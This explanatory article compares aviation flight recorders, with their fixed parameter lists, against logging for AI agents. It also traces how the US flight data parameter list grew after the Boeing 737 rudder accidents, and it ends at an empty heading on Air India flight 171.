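# Why AI agent logs have no fixed parameter list like a flight recorder's

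## What flight recorders and AI agent logs each record

A flight data recorder (FDR) is a crash-protected device that stores measurements of an aircraft in flight, such as altitude and airspeed, for investigators to read after an accident. Regulators decide what it must store before the aircraft flies. The US federal regulation for airliners, *Digital flight data recorders for transport category airplanes* (eCFR), lists 91 numbered items, although an aircraft's age and model determine how many apply. An AI agent is a system in which a language model repeatedly chooses an action, sees the result and chooses again. A coding agent can read files, run programs and delete data, but there appears to be no comparable rule for what its log must record about each action.

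Existing guidance on AI agent logs lists only broad categories of information. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) recommends that developers capture an agent's inputs, tool use, outputs and their outcomes, and reasoning. In *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), the cybersecurity agencies of the Five Eyes countries (Australia, Canada, New Zealand, the United Kingdom and the United States) tell operators to monitor prompts, tool calls, memory, reasoning, decisions and actions, as TechInformed reported. An operator could follow either recommendation and still have to decide what a log entry looks like. Binding rules are scarcer. *Engineering Trustworthy Agentic AI for Critical Systems* (2026) covers four fields and finds an end-to-end traceability requirement only for road vehicles, where it applies to vehicle software. Agents in power systems,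 robotics and communication networks have no equivalent requirement yet.

### The two recorders on an airliner

Large airliners carry two "black boxes", a cockpit voice recorder (CVR) and a flight data recorder (FDR), which help investigators reconstruct the events that led to an accident. The FDR stores numbers and states. Each quantity that the regulation requires it to store is a parameter, and the full set is the parameter list. The regulation also specifies each parameter's range, accuracy, resolution and sampling interval (the time between readings). The US National Transportation Safety Board's *Cockpit Voice Recorders (CVR) and Flight Data Recorders (FDR)* explains that the agency's staff can turn these values into an animation of the flight's last moments, showing the aircraft's attitude, instrument readings and power settings.

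The cockpit voice recorder (CVR) has no parameter list. It records all the sound in the cockpit, including the pilots' voices, radio traffic, engine noise, warnings, and the clicks and pops of equipment, so nobody has to decide beforehand which sounds will matter. Investigators can often tell from the noise alone how fast the engines were running, whether a system failed, or when the landing gear came down.

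Even in aviation, where the parameter list is long and exact, investigators also rely on the cockpit voice recording, which is not divided into parameters. Because the recording has no set parameters, a committee has to listen to it and write a transcript. The committee usually has members from the NTSB, the Federal Aviation Administration, the airline, the manufacturers and the pilots' union. The microphone also picks up private conversation, so Congress forbids the NTSB to release any of the audio, although the board publishes the relevant parts of the transcript.

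### How an AI agent acts

A chatbot mostly answers in words. An agent also has tools, meaning outside functions such as a web browser or a program that runs code, and it decides for itself how to use them to reach a goal. Bolin (2026), in *Unrolling the Codex agent loop*, describes the process inside Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. The same loop, with variations, lies at the centre of other agents:

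1. Ordinary software around the model assembles a prompt. It contains instructions, descriptions of the available tools, the user's request and the history of the run so far.
2. The model processes the prompt and returns either a message for the user or a tool call. A tool call is a request that gives the name of a tool and the arguments to use with it.
3. If the model has returned a tool call, the surrounding software carries it out.
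4. The software adds the result to the history and sends the longer prompt back to the model.

The loop stops when the model returns a message instead of another tool call. A single user request can set off hundreds of tool calls before then.

In Bolin's example, a user asks for an architecture diagram in `README.md`, the file that introduces a software project. To read the file first, the model returns a call to a tool named `shell`. The call's arguments are the command `cat README.md`, which prints the file's contents, and the folder in which to run it. Codex runs the command on the user's computer and adds the file's text to the history, so the model has it when choosing the next step.

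Some tools restrict their arguments much more than others. Bolin's example also includes a weather tool, which takes a latitude and a longitude. Both are numbers with known limits, so an aviation engineer could easily specify them as parameters. The `shell` tool takes a command, which might print a file, erase a folder, install a program or send data to another machine. It is a general-purpose tool, meaning one whose argument is a program, a command or free text.

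As Bolin notes, a coding agent's main output is often the code it writes or edits on the user's machine, so a record of only the closing message would miss most of the work. The history inside the prompt can also be incomplete. Models can take in only a limited amount of text at once, and Codex replaces the history with a shorter version when it grows past a threshold, so anyone who wants a full account of the run has to store one separately.

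### The parts of an agent's log

*Seven simple steps for log analysis in AI systems* (2026) uses "log" for any record generated by the use of an AI system, including model inputs and outputs, tool responses, and details such as times and error codes. The research logger in *From Benchmarks to Behaviors* (2026) records the complete context before each model call, the request exactly as sent to the model's provider, every tool definition and tool call, each change to the agent's memory, and changes to files in the agent's workspace. It also stores both the model name the researcher requested and the one the provider reported, because the same name may not always lead to the same underlying model. Researchers can use these records to look up what information the agent had at each step instead of guessing from the final output.

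*Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (2025) recommends separate logs for each component of an agent, including filters and the code that interprets the model's output, because any of them may have contributed to an incident.

To make such records comparable, engineers agree on a schema, a set of fields with their names, types and meanings. Much of the vocabulary comes from OpenTelemetry, an open-source project for recording what software does. OpenTelemetry's *Observability primer* defines a span as the record of a single operation, and a trace as all the spans that belong to one request. Every span has a name, a start time, an end time and the identifier of its parent, the larger operation it belongs to. OpenTelemetry's *Traces* shows how these identifiers link spans into a tree. An attribute is a named value attached to a span, such as `http.request.method` with the value `GET` for a web request.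 Semantic conventions are agreed names and meanings for attributes, so that two programs store the same fact under the same name.

In the README example, the trace would cover the whole run, from the user's request to the closing message. Each model call and each tool call would have its own span, and the tool's name could be an attribute of the tool-call span.

In all of these formats, the record of an action can be divided into an envelope and a payload. The envelope is the set of fixed fields around the action, such as its time, the tool's name and whether the call succeeded. The payload is the free-form content, made up of the arguments, the results and any messages. The table shows two calls to the same tool, with invented times. The agent reads a file in the first call and deletes it in the second with `rm`, the standard command for removing a file.

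| Field | Part of the record | Reading the file | Deleting the file |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tool name | Envelope | `shell` | `shell` |
| Start time | Envelope | 14:02:07 | 14:02:31 |
| Duration | Envelope | 0.01 seconds | 0.01 seconds |
| Status | Envelope | Success | Success |
| Command | Payload | `cat README.md` | `rm README.md` |
| Result | Payload | The text of the file | Empty |

The two envelopes differ only in the time of day. An investigator who had only the envelopes would know that the agent used its shell twice without an error, but could not tell which call destroyed the file.

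Designers have good reasons to store an action's full content separately from its fixed-size record. *Agent Flight Recorder* (Bindschaedler, Botha and Siebenbrunner, 2026) describes a log that keeps a fixed-size record of each action, with a sequence number, the time and the tool's name. It stores the full content, or payload, elsewhere, and the operator can choose to encrypt it. The record also includes a hash of the payload, a short code that changes if anyone alters the payload. When the operator discloses a payload, an auditor can use the hash to confirm that it is genuine. The operator can disclose three payloads out of a thousand without exposing the rest.

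### Recording at intervals and recording events

An FDR takes readings on a schedule. It runs continuously from the start of the takeoff roll to the end of the landing roll and samples some parameters several times a second. The size of the record is therefore predictable. Airlines must keep at least 25 hours of data, and a parameter sampled once a second produces 90,000 values in that time, whatever happens during the flights.

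Interval recording can also capture sudden changes if someone has first described them as states. For example, the US list includes whether the autopilot is engaged. The recorder stores this status at every reading, so it needs no special entry when a pilot disconnects the autopilot. An investigator can find the disconnection where the value changes, to within one sampling interval.

Software also has a form of interval recording, called a metric. Honeycomb, a vendor of monitoring tools, defines a metric as a number captured at regular intervals that describes the state of a resource, such as a machine, rather than any particular piece of work. Metrics are useful for tracking load and capacity but poorly suited to recording an agent's actions. For example, a reading of memory use every second would reveal very little about which files an agent had changed.

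Agent logs therefore rely mainly on event recording, in which the logger writes an entry, such as a span, whenever something happens. The number of entries depends on what the agent does, so a run might produce three or several hundred, and each may contain a few characters or the whole text of a long document.

The two methods also differ in what a gap means. If a flight recorder should store a parameter once a second and ten seconds are blank, something went wrong with the recorder or its sensor. Ten blank seconds in an event log may mean that the agent did nothing, or that it did something the logger never received. Bindschaedler and colleagues describe a recorder that links each log entry to the one before it. In tests on synthetic workloads, it detected every attempt to edit, delete or reorder entries. But they list completeness as a non-goal. The system doesn't guarantee that every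 event reaches it, and an action that was never recorded leaves no broken link to detect.

### The "flight recorder" comparison

The comparison with aviation has become popular. In *AI needs the equivalent of the 'black box' in aviation*, Murdick and Vogel (2025) called for a "flight data recorder" for AI systems in general. Researchers have since designed several for agents, including the *Agent Flight Recorder* and the open-source "black-box recorder" described in *NovaFabric* (Seyedkazemi Ardebili, 2026). *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) proposes an "AI agent interaction recorder" with access rules modelled on those for flight recorders.

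These designs mostly adopt aviation's protection of the record but not its parameter list. *Hardware-rooted attestation for AI-agent evidence* (2026) attributes the value of an FDR to custody, because parties other than the operator seal the device and control how it is opened and read. It notes that neither safeguard has anything to do with what the device records. Seyedkazemi Ardebili has a similar emphasis. Of the four questions he expects after an incident, one is what exactly the agent did. The others are whether the record is trustworthy, whether anyone can inspect or reproduce the run later, and what changed and what else was affected.

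Bindschaedler and colleagues attach eight fields to every action, the closest thing to a fixed list in these proposals. One field holds the action the model proposed, another any human approval, another the command that actually ran, and another its effects. The designers can fix these fields in advance, but not their contents, because each field describes a role that something plays in any action. The execution field might hold `cat README.md` or a ten-page program, and no range or resolution applies to either. *Law at the Speed of AI* similarly separates a short record of every event that falls under its rules from an encrypted recording of the payload, which is made only if the parties agree to it. The payload recording is more like a CVR than an FDR because it keeps the content whole and leaves the interpretation for later.

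The fields of a log's envelope can be named before an agent acts. It is harder to name in advance what is worth recording in the payload, and keeping the whole payload does not fully solve the problem. With a flight recorder's parameter list, engineers know what to test before the first flight, and investigators know which readings should be present. The list also gives each quantity the same meaning on every aircraft the rule covers. A log could preserve every word passed between a model and its tools and still provide none of these three things.

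## How a flight-data parameter is specified

Outside the United States, much of the technical detail in parameter lists comes from ED-112, a standard for crash-protected recorders. The European Organisation for Civil Aviation Equipment (EUROCAE), an industry body with no power to make law, publishes the standard. According to EUROCAE's *Crash-Protected and Lightweight Flight Recorders*, a working group called WG-118 maintains it, and the group's chairs and secretary come from private companies. The group's task is to define recorders that give accident investigators the data they need. EUROCAE lists the latest full edition, ED-112B, at €405 for non-members.

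### What ED-112 covers and who must follow it

EUROCAE's *Minimum Operational Performance Specification for Crash Protected Airborne Recorder Systems* (ED-112, 2023) sets out what a recorder must survive and defines the data it must store. It keeps these requirements largely separate. One section contains the requirements common to all crash-protected recorders, and separate parts cover cockpit sound, flight data, images and text messages.

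Acron Aviation's *FA5000 Series Cockpit Voice & Flight Data Recorders* describes a product built to ED-112 that withstands an impact of 3,400 g, an hour at 1,100 °C and ten hours at 260 °C. But a recorder could pass these survival tests and still be of little use if it had stored the wrong quantities, or stored the right ones too rarely. The part of ED-112 on flight data is meant to prevent this.

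The standard becomes binding when regulators refer to it or copy from it. The International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), a United Nations agency, sets standards for operating aircraft in Annex 6 to its founding convention, and member states write them into their own rules. The *Investigative Technologies Aviation Rulemaking Committee Final Report* (2025), written by a committee advising the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), reports that ICAO based its current parameter table on ED-112A, the 2013 edition, leaving out a few items. The full table applies to aeroplane models whose manufacturers applied for approval after 1 January 2023.

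*AS-2 Flight Recorders* (2018), issued by Singapore's aviation authority, CAAS, reproduces ICAO's 82 parameters. It also requires recorders to meet the crash and fire specifications in ED-112 or an equivalent document.

The European Union and the United Kingdom refer to ED-112 in texts called "acceptable means of compliance", which describe one accepted way to satisfy a rule. For new airliners, the text lists the parameters and refers to ED-112A for their ranges, sampling intervals, accuracy and resolution. An operator can propose another method but has to convince the regulator that it meets the rule.

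The United States has its own parameter list, which does not cite ED-112, but its hardware rules draw on EUROCAE's work. The airliner rule in the eCFR requires aircraft built since April 2010 to carry recorders that meet an FAA equipment order, TSO-C124a, or a later version. When the FAA proposed that order in 1995, it referred to ED-55, the predecessor of ED-112. The same model of recorder can therefore pass the same crash tests for two countries but store different parameters in each.

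### The entry for pressure altitude

Pressure altitude is height calculated from air pressure, on the assumption that the atmosphere is in a standard state. UK CAA's *AMC5 CAT.IDE.A.190 Flight data recorder*, from the country's Civil Aviation Authority (CAA), specifies it with four values:

- The range runs from −1,000 ft to the aircraft's maximum certificated altitude plus 5,000 ft.
- The sampling interval is one second.
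- The accuracy limit is between ±100 ft and ±700 ft.
- The resolution, meaning the smallest step the readout should show, is 5 ft.

This UK text covers aeroplanes that first received a certificate by March 1998. Singapore's version of the ICAO table has the same four values, so the entry has changed little though the list has grown.

The accuracy limit for recorded altitude depends on height. UK CAA's *Flight Data Recorder for Aeroplane Accidents Investigation* (1990) reproduces the underlying table, which at room temperature allows errors of up to 100 ft at sea level, 300 ft at 20,000 ft and 700 ft at 50,000 ft. The limit widens partly because air pressure falls more slowly the higher an aircraft climbs. In the table, pressure drops by about 27 millimetres of mercury over the first 1,000 ft above sea level, but by only about 5 millimetres per 1,000 ft between 40,000 and 50,000 ft, so the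 same error in measuring pressure produces an altitude error about five times as large.

Recording altitude in 5 ft steps is useful even when the value could be 700 ft out, because the difference between two readings can be much more accurate than either reading alone. A sensor that reads too high now will probably read too high by a similar amount a second later. With 5 ft steps, an investigator could detect a climb of 300 ft a minute from two consecutive readings.

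The range and resolution also determine how many bits the parameter needs. For an aircraft with a maximum certificated altitude of 45,000 ft, the range is −1,000 ft to 50,000 ft, which gives 10,201 possible values at a resolution of 5 ft. Thirteen bits can distinguish only 8,192 values, so each reading needs 14. FDRs usually store data in 12-bit "words", so an altitude reading does not fit in one word.

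Other parameters need much less space per reading or more frequent readings. The table compares pressure altitude with two other entries from the UK text, vertical acceleration and the master warning, which alerts the crew to a serious fault. The last three rows are calculated from the ranges, resolutions and intervals.

| | Pressure altitude | Vertical acceleration | Master warning |
|---|---|---|---|
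| Range | −1,000 ft to 50,000 ft (in this example) | −3 g to +6 g | On or off |
| Sampling interval | 1 second | 0.125 seconds | 1 second |
| Accuracy limit | ±100 ft to ±700 ft | ±1% of maximum range, excluding a fixed offset of up to 5% | None |
| Resolution | 5 ft | 0.004 g | None |
| Possible values | 10,201 | 2,251 | 2 |
| Bits per reading | 14 | 12 | 1 |
| Bits per second | 14 | 96 | 1 |

The master warning is a "discrete", a parameter with a few separate states instead of a continuous scale. It is either on or off, so it has no accuracy limit or resolution and needs only one bit. A 12-bit word can hold twelve such parameters. A jet engine's thrust reverser has three states (stowed, in transit and reverse), so it needs two bits.

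Technicians can test whether an installed recording system meets its accuracy limits, which apply to the whole path from sensor to readout. *Flight Data Recorder Read-Out*, a 2005 study by the BEA, France's accident investigation agency, gives an example for an aileron, the hinged surface on a wing that rolls the aircraft. A separate instrument measured the aileron at −15 degrees, while the recording system's output converted to −13.4 degrees. The 1.6-degree error was within the 2-degree limit. This test works only because the aileron has a true position that technicians can measure independently of the recording system.

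### How the recorder arranges the data

Most of the data on an FDR comes from other systems on the aircraft, such as the engines and cockpit displays. A data acquisition unit samples each of their signals at the required interval and sends the results to the recorder as a stream of words. ARINC 717, an airline industry standard, specifies how the stream is arranged.

The stream repeats the same layout, called a frame, every four seconds. Each frame contains four one-second subframes with the same number of words. A parameter's position in the frame identifies it, so the recorder need not store a name or a time beside each reading. One word in every subframe holds a known pattern that marks where the subframe begins. Koppel, writing for an avionics vendor, explains that a recorder must find four of these markers before it can store anything, so it misses the first four to eight seconds after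 power-up.

The 1990 UK specification includes a sample layout with 64 words a second. Vertical acceleration, which needs eight readings a second, occupies every eighth word from word 4 to word 60. Word 58 holds the fine part of pressure altitude every second, while word 19 alternates each second between the coarse part and the position of the wing flaps.

Altitude can be split between a coarse word and a fine word because it cannot change very fast. If the fine word counted steps of 5 ft, it would run out of values after 20,480 ft and start again from zero, and the coarse word would show how many times this had happened. No airliner can climb or fall 20,000 ft in two seconds, so a coarse reading every other second is enough to keep track of the restarts.

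Larger frames leave room for more parameters. *The Evolution of Flight Data Analysis* (Campbell, 2021) lists recording rates of 128 words a second for the Airbus A330, 256 for the Embraer 170 and 1,024 for the Airbus A380. ARINC's *Flight Data Acquisition and Recording System* (2011) also supports 1,024 words a second, although Koppel gives 2,048 as the maximum for some aircraft. The Boeing 787 uses an Ethernet network instead.

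Even at 1,024 words a second, a flight recorder produces little data by modern standards. Each second takes 12,288 bits, or 1,536 bytes, so the 25 hours that the US rule and Singapore's specification both require come to about 138 megabytes.

### Why investigators need the frame's documentation

Leaving out parameter names saves space but makes the recording unreadable on its own. To read the recording, an investigator needs a data frame layout document, which gives each parameter's location and the formula for converting the stored number into a physical unit.

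In the French study's example, the document for one aircraft places airspeed in word 19 of every subframe, using all 12 bits, and gives a conversion factor of 0.25006. A value of 1,000 in word 19 therefore means an airspeed of about 250 knots. In the UK's 64-word sample layout, however, word 19 holds altitude and flap positions. An investigator who applied the French document to a recording in the UK layout would misread flap positions as plausible airspeeds.

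Missing documents have delayed investigations. In September 1989 a Boeing 737 operated by USAir ran off the runway at LaGuardia Airport in New York during a rejected takeoff, killing two passengers. According to a 1991 NTSB letter, investigators asked the airline for the parameter list and conversion formulas, but the airline did not have them readily available because it read its recorders with an automated process developed by the manufacturer. The BEA studied the problem in 2005 and still found operators whose documents were incomplete, out of date or missing. Operators can also reprogram the acquisition unit, which makes an accurate document wrong until someone updates it.

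US airlines must now by law keep enough documentation to convert the data, and Singapore has a similar requirement. Campbell describes a proposal to store the documentation in the recorder's own memory, which would be more robust. Without such a measure, investigators may have to wait for the documentation before they can interpret even a complete, undamaged recording.

### Why the list follows the aircraft's sensors

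When regulators write a parameter list, they usually consider what the aircraft already measures as well as what an investigator might want to know. In the US rule, 31 of the 91 items, including wind speed, icing and the altitude selected by the crew, apply only "when an information source is installed". According to the rule, this phrase is not intended to require any change in the aircraft's equipment, so an aircraft without an ice detector does not have to record icing.

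In ICAO's table, as Singapore reproduces it, an asterisk marks 63 of the 82 parameters. The recorder must store these only if the crew or the aircraft's systems already use a source of that data. The other 19, including altitude, airspeed, heading and engine power, are mandatory on every aeroplane the table covers.

Cost is the main reason for this approach. The FAA committee explains that a new parameter may require new wiring or a change to the system that produces the data. Many of those systems are critical to safety, so adding even one value to an existing data connection can cost hundreds of thousands or millions of dollars to design and certify. European and British rules therefore exempt existing aeroplane models from ED-112A's new parameters if recording them would require changes beyond the recording system. Manufacturers can meet the same requirements much more cheaply on a new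 model because they can plan the connections from the start.

The resulting list is a compromise between what investigators want and what the aircraft can supply at a reasonable price. The compromise makes the list easier to implement, since a sensor or computer usually produces each value already. It also makes a parameter's absence only weak evidence that investigators have no use for it.

### What makes a fixed list possible

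Before an airliner carries passengers, its manufacturer decides which surfaces can move and which switches the crew can operate, and a regulator approves the design. Under the 1990 UK specification, the CAA could require extra parameters for any "novel or unique" feature of an aeroplane. Even if the feature was new to aviation, its designers could describe it to the regulator before the aircraft entered service.

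The aircraft's design also sets limits on most values. An aileron can move only between its stops, and a certificate specifies how high the aircraft may fly. Engineers can use these limits to calculate how many bits each reading needs. The meaning of a reading is also fixed, so an airspeed of 250 knots is the same measurement on every flight, whatever the pilots were trying to do.

Physics limits how much a flight parameter can change between readings. An airliner descending at a very fast 6,000 ft a minute loses 100 ft each second, so an investigator can estimate its altitude between two readings with little risk of a large error. Singapore's table sets the interval between readings according to how quickly each quantity can change, from a sixteenth of a second for acceleration to 64 seconds for the aircraft's computed weight. The Code of Federal Regulations' *Airplane Flight Recorder Specifications*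 (2012) requires recorded values to stay within their accuracy limits even when a parameter is changing "at the maximum rate attainable", a requirement that can be written only for a parameter that has a maximum rate.

Physical laws also connect the parameters, so investigators can use some to check others or to calculate quantities that were not recorded. If an aircraft's heading is swinging to the right, its roll reading should show a bank to the right, and a mismatch suggests a faulty sensor or a decoding error. Early recorders stored only about five parameters, and investigators calculated many of the others. Campbell explains that they worked out the rate of climb from altitude and time, and the angle of bank from airspeed and the rate of turn. They could also estimate when the engine thrust had changed by plotting the aircraft's total energy.

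These physical limits help less with switches. A warning that came on and went off between two readings might leave no trace, and nobody could infer it from the laws of motion. Designers can reduce this risk by sampling more often. For example, the 1990 UK specification requires one reading a second from the switches that detect whether the wheels are on the ground, but recommends four a second for the main landing gear.

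Text messages do not fit the parameter list, because nobody can specify a range or resolution for the written instructions that air traffic controllers send to a cockpit over a data link. According to Campbell, ICAO originally planned to require a recording only of messages that affected the aircraft's path, but these would have been difficult to separate from the rest, so the requirement became to record them all. Singapore's specification requires the complete contents of messages between controllers and pilots and, as far as practicable, the time each message appeared to the crew and the time of any response. In the terms used for agent logs, the times belong to the envelope and the message is the payload.

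## How the aviation list grew, and what it still leaves out

US regulators built today's parameter list over half a century. Several additions followed accidents in which the flight data recorder met every requirement but did not store what investigators needed.

### From five parameters to 91

*Aviation Recorder Overview* (Grossi, 2006) traces the US requirement for flight recorders to a series of airline crashes in the early 1940s. Aviation authorities issued recorder rules twice in that decade and withdrew them both times, in 1944 and 1948, because no suitable device was available. A third rule, issued in 1957, lasted. It required airliners that weighed more than 12,500 pounds and flew above 25,000 ft to record altitude, airspeed, heading, vertical acceleration and time by July 1958.

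Recorders of the period used a separate stylus to scratch a line for each parameter on metal foil. The foil moved at about six inches an hour, so a minute of flight took up a tenth of an inch, and investigators had to read the scratches through a microscope.

In 1972 the FAA added pitch, roll, engine thrust, lateral acceleration and several other parameters, but only for aircraft types certified after September 1969. The Boeing 737 was certified earlier, so Boeing could keep building it, and airlines could keep flying it, under the 1957 list.

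In the 30 years after the 1957 rule, the NTSB and its predecessor asked many times for better recorders and longer parameter lists. According to Grossi, the FAA repeatedly cited cost as its main reason for refusing. After several prominent accidents in the early 1980s, the agency issued new rules in 1987 and 1988, which replaced foil with digital recording and divided the fleet into tiers.

| Rule | Parameters | Aircraft covered |
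|---|---|---|
| 1957 | 5 | Airliners over 12,500 pounds that flew above 25,000 ft |
| 1972 | The original 5, plus attitude, thrust, lateral acceleration, flaps, flight controls and others | Types certified after September 1969 |
| 1987 and 1988 | 6, 11, 17 or about 30 | Depended on the age of the type and of the individual aircraft |
| 1997 | 18, 22, 34, 57 or 88 | Depends on build date and existing equipment |
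| 2008 | 3 more, making 91 | Boeing 737s built after August 2000 |

The lowest tier in the 1987 rules consisted of the original five parameters and microphone keying, which marks when a pilot transmits by radio. Many official documents call this tier "five parameters" because they don't count time. It covered older aircraft types, including any 737 built before 26 May 1989, and the FAA gave their operators until May 1995 to record 11 parameters.

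### The Boeing 737 rudder accidents

On 3 March 1991, United Airlines flight 585, a Boeing 737, was turning to land at Colorado Springs when it rolled rapidly to the right, pitched down and hit the ground, killing all 25 people on board. The flight recorder had stored altitude, airspeed, heading, vertical acceleration and microphone keying, as the rule required for an aircraft of that age. The NTSB's *Safety Recommendation* (1995) lists what investigators lacked: pitch and roll, engine thrust, lateral and longitudinal acceleration, and the positions of the control wheel, the rudder pedals and the surfaces that steer the aircraft. The NTSB closed its investigation without finding a probable cause.

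On 8 September 1994 another 737, USAir flight 427, rolled to the left on its approach to Pittsburgh and dived into the ground, killing all 132 people on board. The airline had upgraded the plane's recorder ahead of the 1995 deadline. The FAA's *Revisions to Digital Flight Data Recorder Regulations for Boeing 737 Airplanes* (1999) lists the recorder's 13 parameters, which included pitch, roll and the position of the control column. None of them covered the rudder, the rudder pedals or lateral acceleration.

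The rudder is a hinged surface on the tail that swings the nose left or right. Investigators noticed early that flight 427's heading had changed very quickly, which suggested that the rudder had moved without a command from the pilots. But heading is only the result of a movement, so they could not tell from it whether a pilot had pressed a pedal, the rudder had malfunctioned, or the yaw damper, which moves the rudder automatically, had acted.

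Between 1991 and 1995 the NTSB also investigated 28 less serious incidents of odd rudder behaviour or unexplained rolls on 737s. The rules required each of these aircraft to record only five parameters, so investigators had little evidence beyond the crews' recollections.

The investigations of two other accidents in 1994 went differently. An ATR 72 turboprop that crashed near Roselawn, Indiana, carried a recorder with 98 parameters, and the NTSB identified the key events within hours of receiving it. As the wing flaps retracted, the angle between the wing and the oncoming air rose to 5 degrees, the autopilot disconnected, and within a quarter of a second the ailerons swung almost to their limit. The board issued urgent recommendations within days, before it had determined the cause.

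A Saab 340B that lost both engines over Louisiana recorded 128 parameters. The data showed that the crew had moved the power levers to a position that the flight manual prohibits in the air, so the NTSB could rule out a propeller fault. The law did not require either of these long lists, but the manufacturers and the airline had chosen to record more than it required.

The NTSB's letter explains why the required list covered flight controls so poorly. For decades, many of the accidents the board investigated involved wind shear, takeoff overruns or crews flying into terrain, and relatively few involved a loss of control in roll or yaw. Regulators had therefore concentrated on the aircraft's performance, such as its speed and altitude, and given less attention to the surfaces that steer it. The recorders' capacity also limited the list.

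The existing rules also let an airline record either the pilot's control or the surface it moves, provided that one could be calculated from the other. This assumed that a fault would not break the link between them. In the 737 investigations, however, the NTSB found that some failures could move a surface independently of the cockpit controls. In those cases the pedal's position would not reliably show the rudder's, so the board now wanted both recorded.

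### The 1995 recommendations and the 1997 rule

On 22 February 1995 the NTSB sent the FAA three recommendations:

- A-95-25 asked for an urgent upgrade of every airline 737 by the end of that year. The new parameters were lateral acceleration, and the pilots' inputs and the surface positions for pitch, roll and yaw.
- A-95-26 asked for a list of 24 parameters on other airliner types still in production, and on two older types, by January 1998 or, for noisier aircraft, by the end of 1999.
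- A-95-27 asked for a much longer list, and at least 25 hours of recording, on aircraft that entered service after 1996.

According to the letter, upgrading a 737 would cost between $10,000 and $20,000, and as many as 1,000 aircraft needed it. The broader upgrade in A-95-26 could cost up to $70,000 for an older aircraft. The NTSB spread this sum over ten years of service, assuming three departures a day with 65% of 150 seats filled. Such an aircraft would carry about 1.07 million passengers in that time, so the upgrade would cost less than seven cents per passenger.

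The FAA agreed with the content of A-95-25 but refused its deadline. *Revisions to Digital Flight Data Recorder Rules* (FAA, 1997) argued that a deadline of December 1995 would have grounded many aircraft, and that airlines might have had to modify the same 737s again to meet the other two recommendations. The final rule, published on 17 July 1997, set out 88 parameters and gave airlines until August 2001 to upgrade existing aircraft. The "urgent" parameters, which are items 12 to 18 of today's list, therefore became compulsory more than five years later than the NTSB had wanted.

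Several companies objected that the FAA was applying the lessons of one aircraft, the 737, to all aircraft. AVRO International Aerospace, a manufacturer, thought the list had been designed around a single type with a small number of accidents. Fairchild Aircraft noted that airliners with 10 to 19 seats had no history of unexplained accidents. The FAA conceded that the rule could look this way, but replied that the parameters described functions common to all aeroplanes. It added that something similar might happen to another type, since nobody yet knew what had caused the 737 accidents.

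Airbus instead objected that investigators could calculate some of the proposed values, such as sideslip angle, from other data. The NTSB considered such calculations less reliable than direct recordings because they could involve too many variables, and the FAA agreed. Investigators had managed for decades by calculating what early recorders left out, but the 737 cases had shown that this helped little when the fault lay in the relationship between two quantities.

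### Three parameters for one aircraft type

Even the 88-item list left out what the yaw damper was doing, which mattered to the case that had prompted the list, flight 427. In its final report on the flight, published in March 1999, the NTSB concluded that a valve in the rudder's hydraulic power unit had jammed, and that the rudder had most likely moved opposite to the pilots' command. The board also found the 1997 rule inadequate because it did not require a record of the yaw damper's activity.

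The concern had grown in February 1999, when the rudder of a US Airways Metrojet 737 moved slowly to its limit at cruising altitude. The crew regained normal control only after switching on the standby rudder system, and early examinations of the aircraft found no fault that would explain the movement.

In April 1999 the NTSB asked, in recommendations A-99-28 and A-99-29, for flight recorders on all airline 737s to record more parameters. Three of these were new to the list: whether the yaw damper was on, what it was commanding the rudder to do, and the status of the standby rudder. With this information, investigators could quickly distinguish a yaw damper event from a pilot's input or a rudder fault. The FAA proposed the change in November 1999, with deadlines in 2000 and 2001.

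The final rule took another nine years, and by then the aircraft had changed. Boeing began fitting the necessary recording equipment to new 737s in July 2000. In October 2002 the FAA ordered airlines to replace the rudder control system on every 737 by November 2008. The airlines' trade association estimated that the worldwide fleet had flown about 74 million hours since 1999 without a reported rudder control event, compared with nine events in about 57 million hours between 1991 and 1999.

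On 2 December 2008 the FAA (2008) made the three parameters compulsory only for 737s built after 18 August 2000, all of which already had the equipment to record them. Upgrading the 982 older aeroplanes would have cost about $199.5 million, or roughly $203,000 each. The FAA could not justify that cost to monitor a rudder system that airlines had already replaced.

The three parameters (yaw damper status, yaw damper command and standby rudder valve status) are now items 89 to 91 in the eCFR. They are in the same list as altitude and airspeed, but the rule requires them only on 737s. They are there because of one suspected fault in that aircraft, and they became compulsory only after the FAA had ordered the fault removed.

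### Changes in the ED-112 standard

The international standard has also gone through several editions. EUROCAE published ED-55 in May 1990, and the NTSB used its ranges, accuracies and sampling intervals in the 1995 proposals. In 1997 the FAA matched ED-55 where it could but decided that the standard alone would not satisfy the NTSB. ED-112 later replaced ED-55 and was revised as ED-112A in 2013.

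The next revision, EUROCAE's *ED-112B* (2023), covers the information that electronic displays show to the crew and the crew's use of switches and selectors. Both additions reflect a new ICAO requirement. The US list already includes the format of some displays, from which an investigator can tell what kind of page was on a screen, while the new material covers the information on that page. Investigators need that information when a crew has responded sensibly to a wrong reading, because the response would look like a mistake if the recorder stored only the true value.

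EUROCAE's *ED-112B Change1* (2025) deals mainly with recorder survival. It revises the tests for deep-sea pressure and seawater immersion, and adds wording agreed for a related standard, ED-155A.

Regulators have also occasionally had to loosen the list. FAA's *Revisions to Digital Flight Data Recorder Requirements* (2002) widened some recording ranges because certain aircraft could not meet the existing specification without an expensive modification the agency had never intended.

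### Crew conversation and the cockpit voice recorder

None of these editions turned the crew's conversation into parameters. The CVR has a separate history, which began when the NTSB's predecessor recommended recording what pilots say. A 1960 FAA study found that this was possible despite noisy cockpits and limited recording technology. The FAA then required CVRs on turbine-powered airliners by July 1966 and on pressurised airliners with four piston engines by January 1967.

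The equipment proposed after the study would record radio calls, the intercom and other conversation in the cockpit. It would give each crew member a separate channel and keep the last 30 minutes. These requirements assign voices to channels and set the length of the recording, but they don't limit what anyone may say.

Recording cockpit sound preserves the exact words, tone and hesitation of each remark, including remarks that a regulator had not expected. If the recorder instead stored a code for each type of remark on a regulator's list, such as "reads checklist" or "questions the other pilot's action", someone would have to decide which code applied, and those details would be lost. Any remark that the regulator had not expected would have no code.

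A cockpit voice recording has no parameters, but it can still be too short or stop too soon. The Federal Register (2008) lists eight accidents and incidents in which the NTSB had trouble with short voice recordings or with recorders that lost power. One was Swissair flight 111, which crashed off Nova Scotia in September 1998 with 229 people on board. Both of its recorders stopped nearly six minutes before the aircraft hit the water.

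By 2006 the NTSB had also recommended a two-hour colour video recording of the entire cockpit on airliners that already carried both a cockpit voice recorder and a flight data recorder. The FAA's 2005 proposal for new recorder rules left this out. Like a voice recording, the video would capture actions that nobody had thought to put on the parameter list.

### What the recorders showed on Air India flight 171

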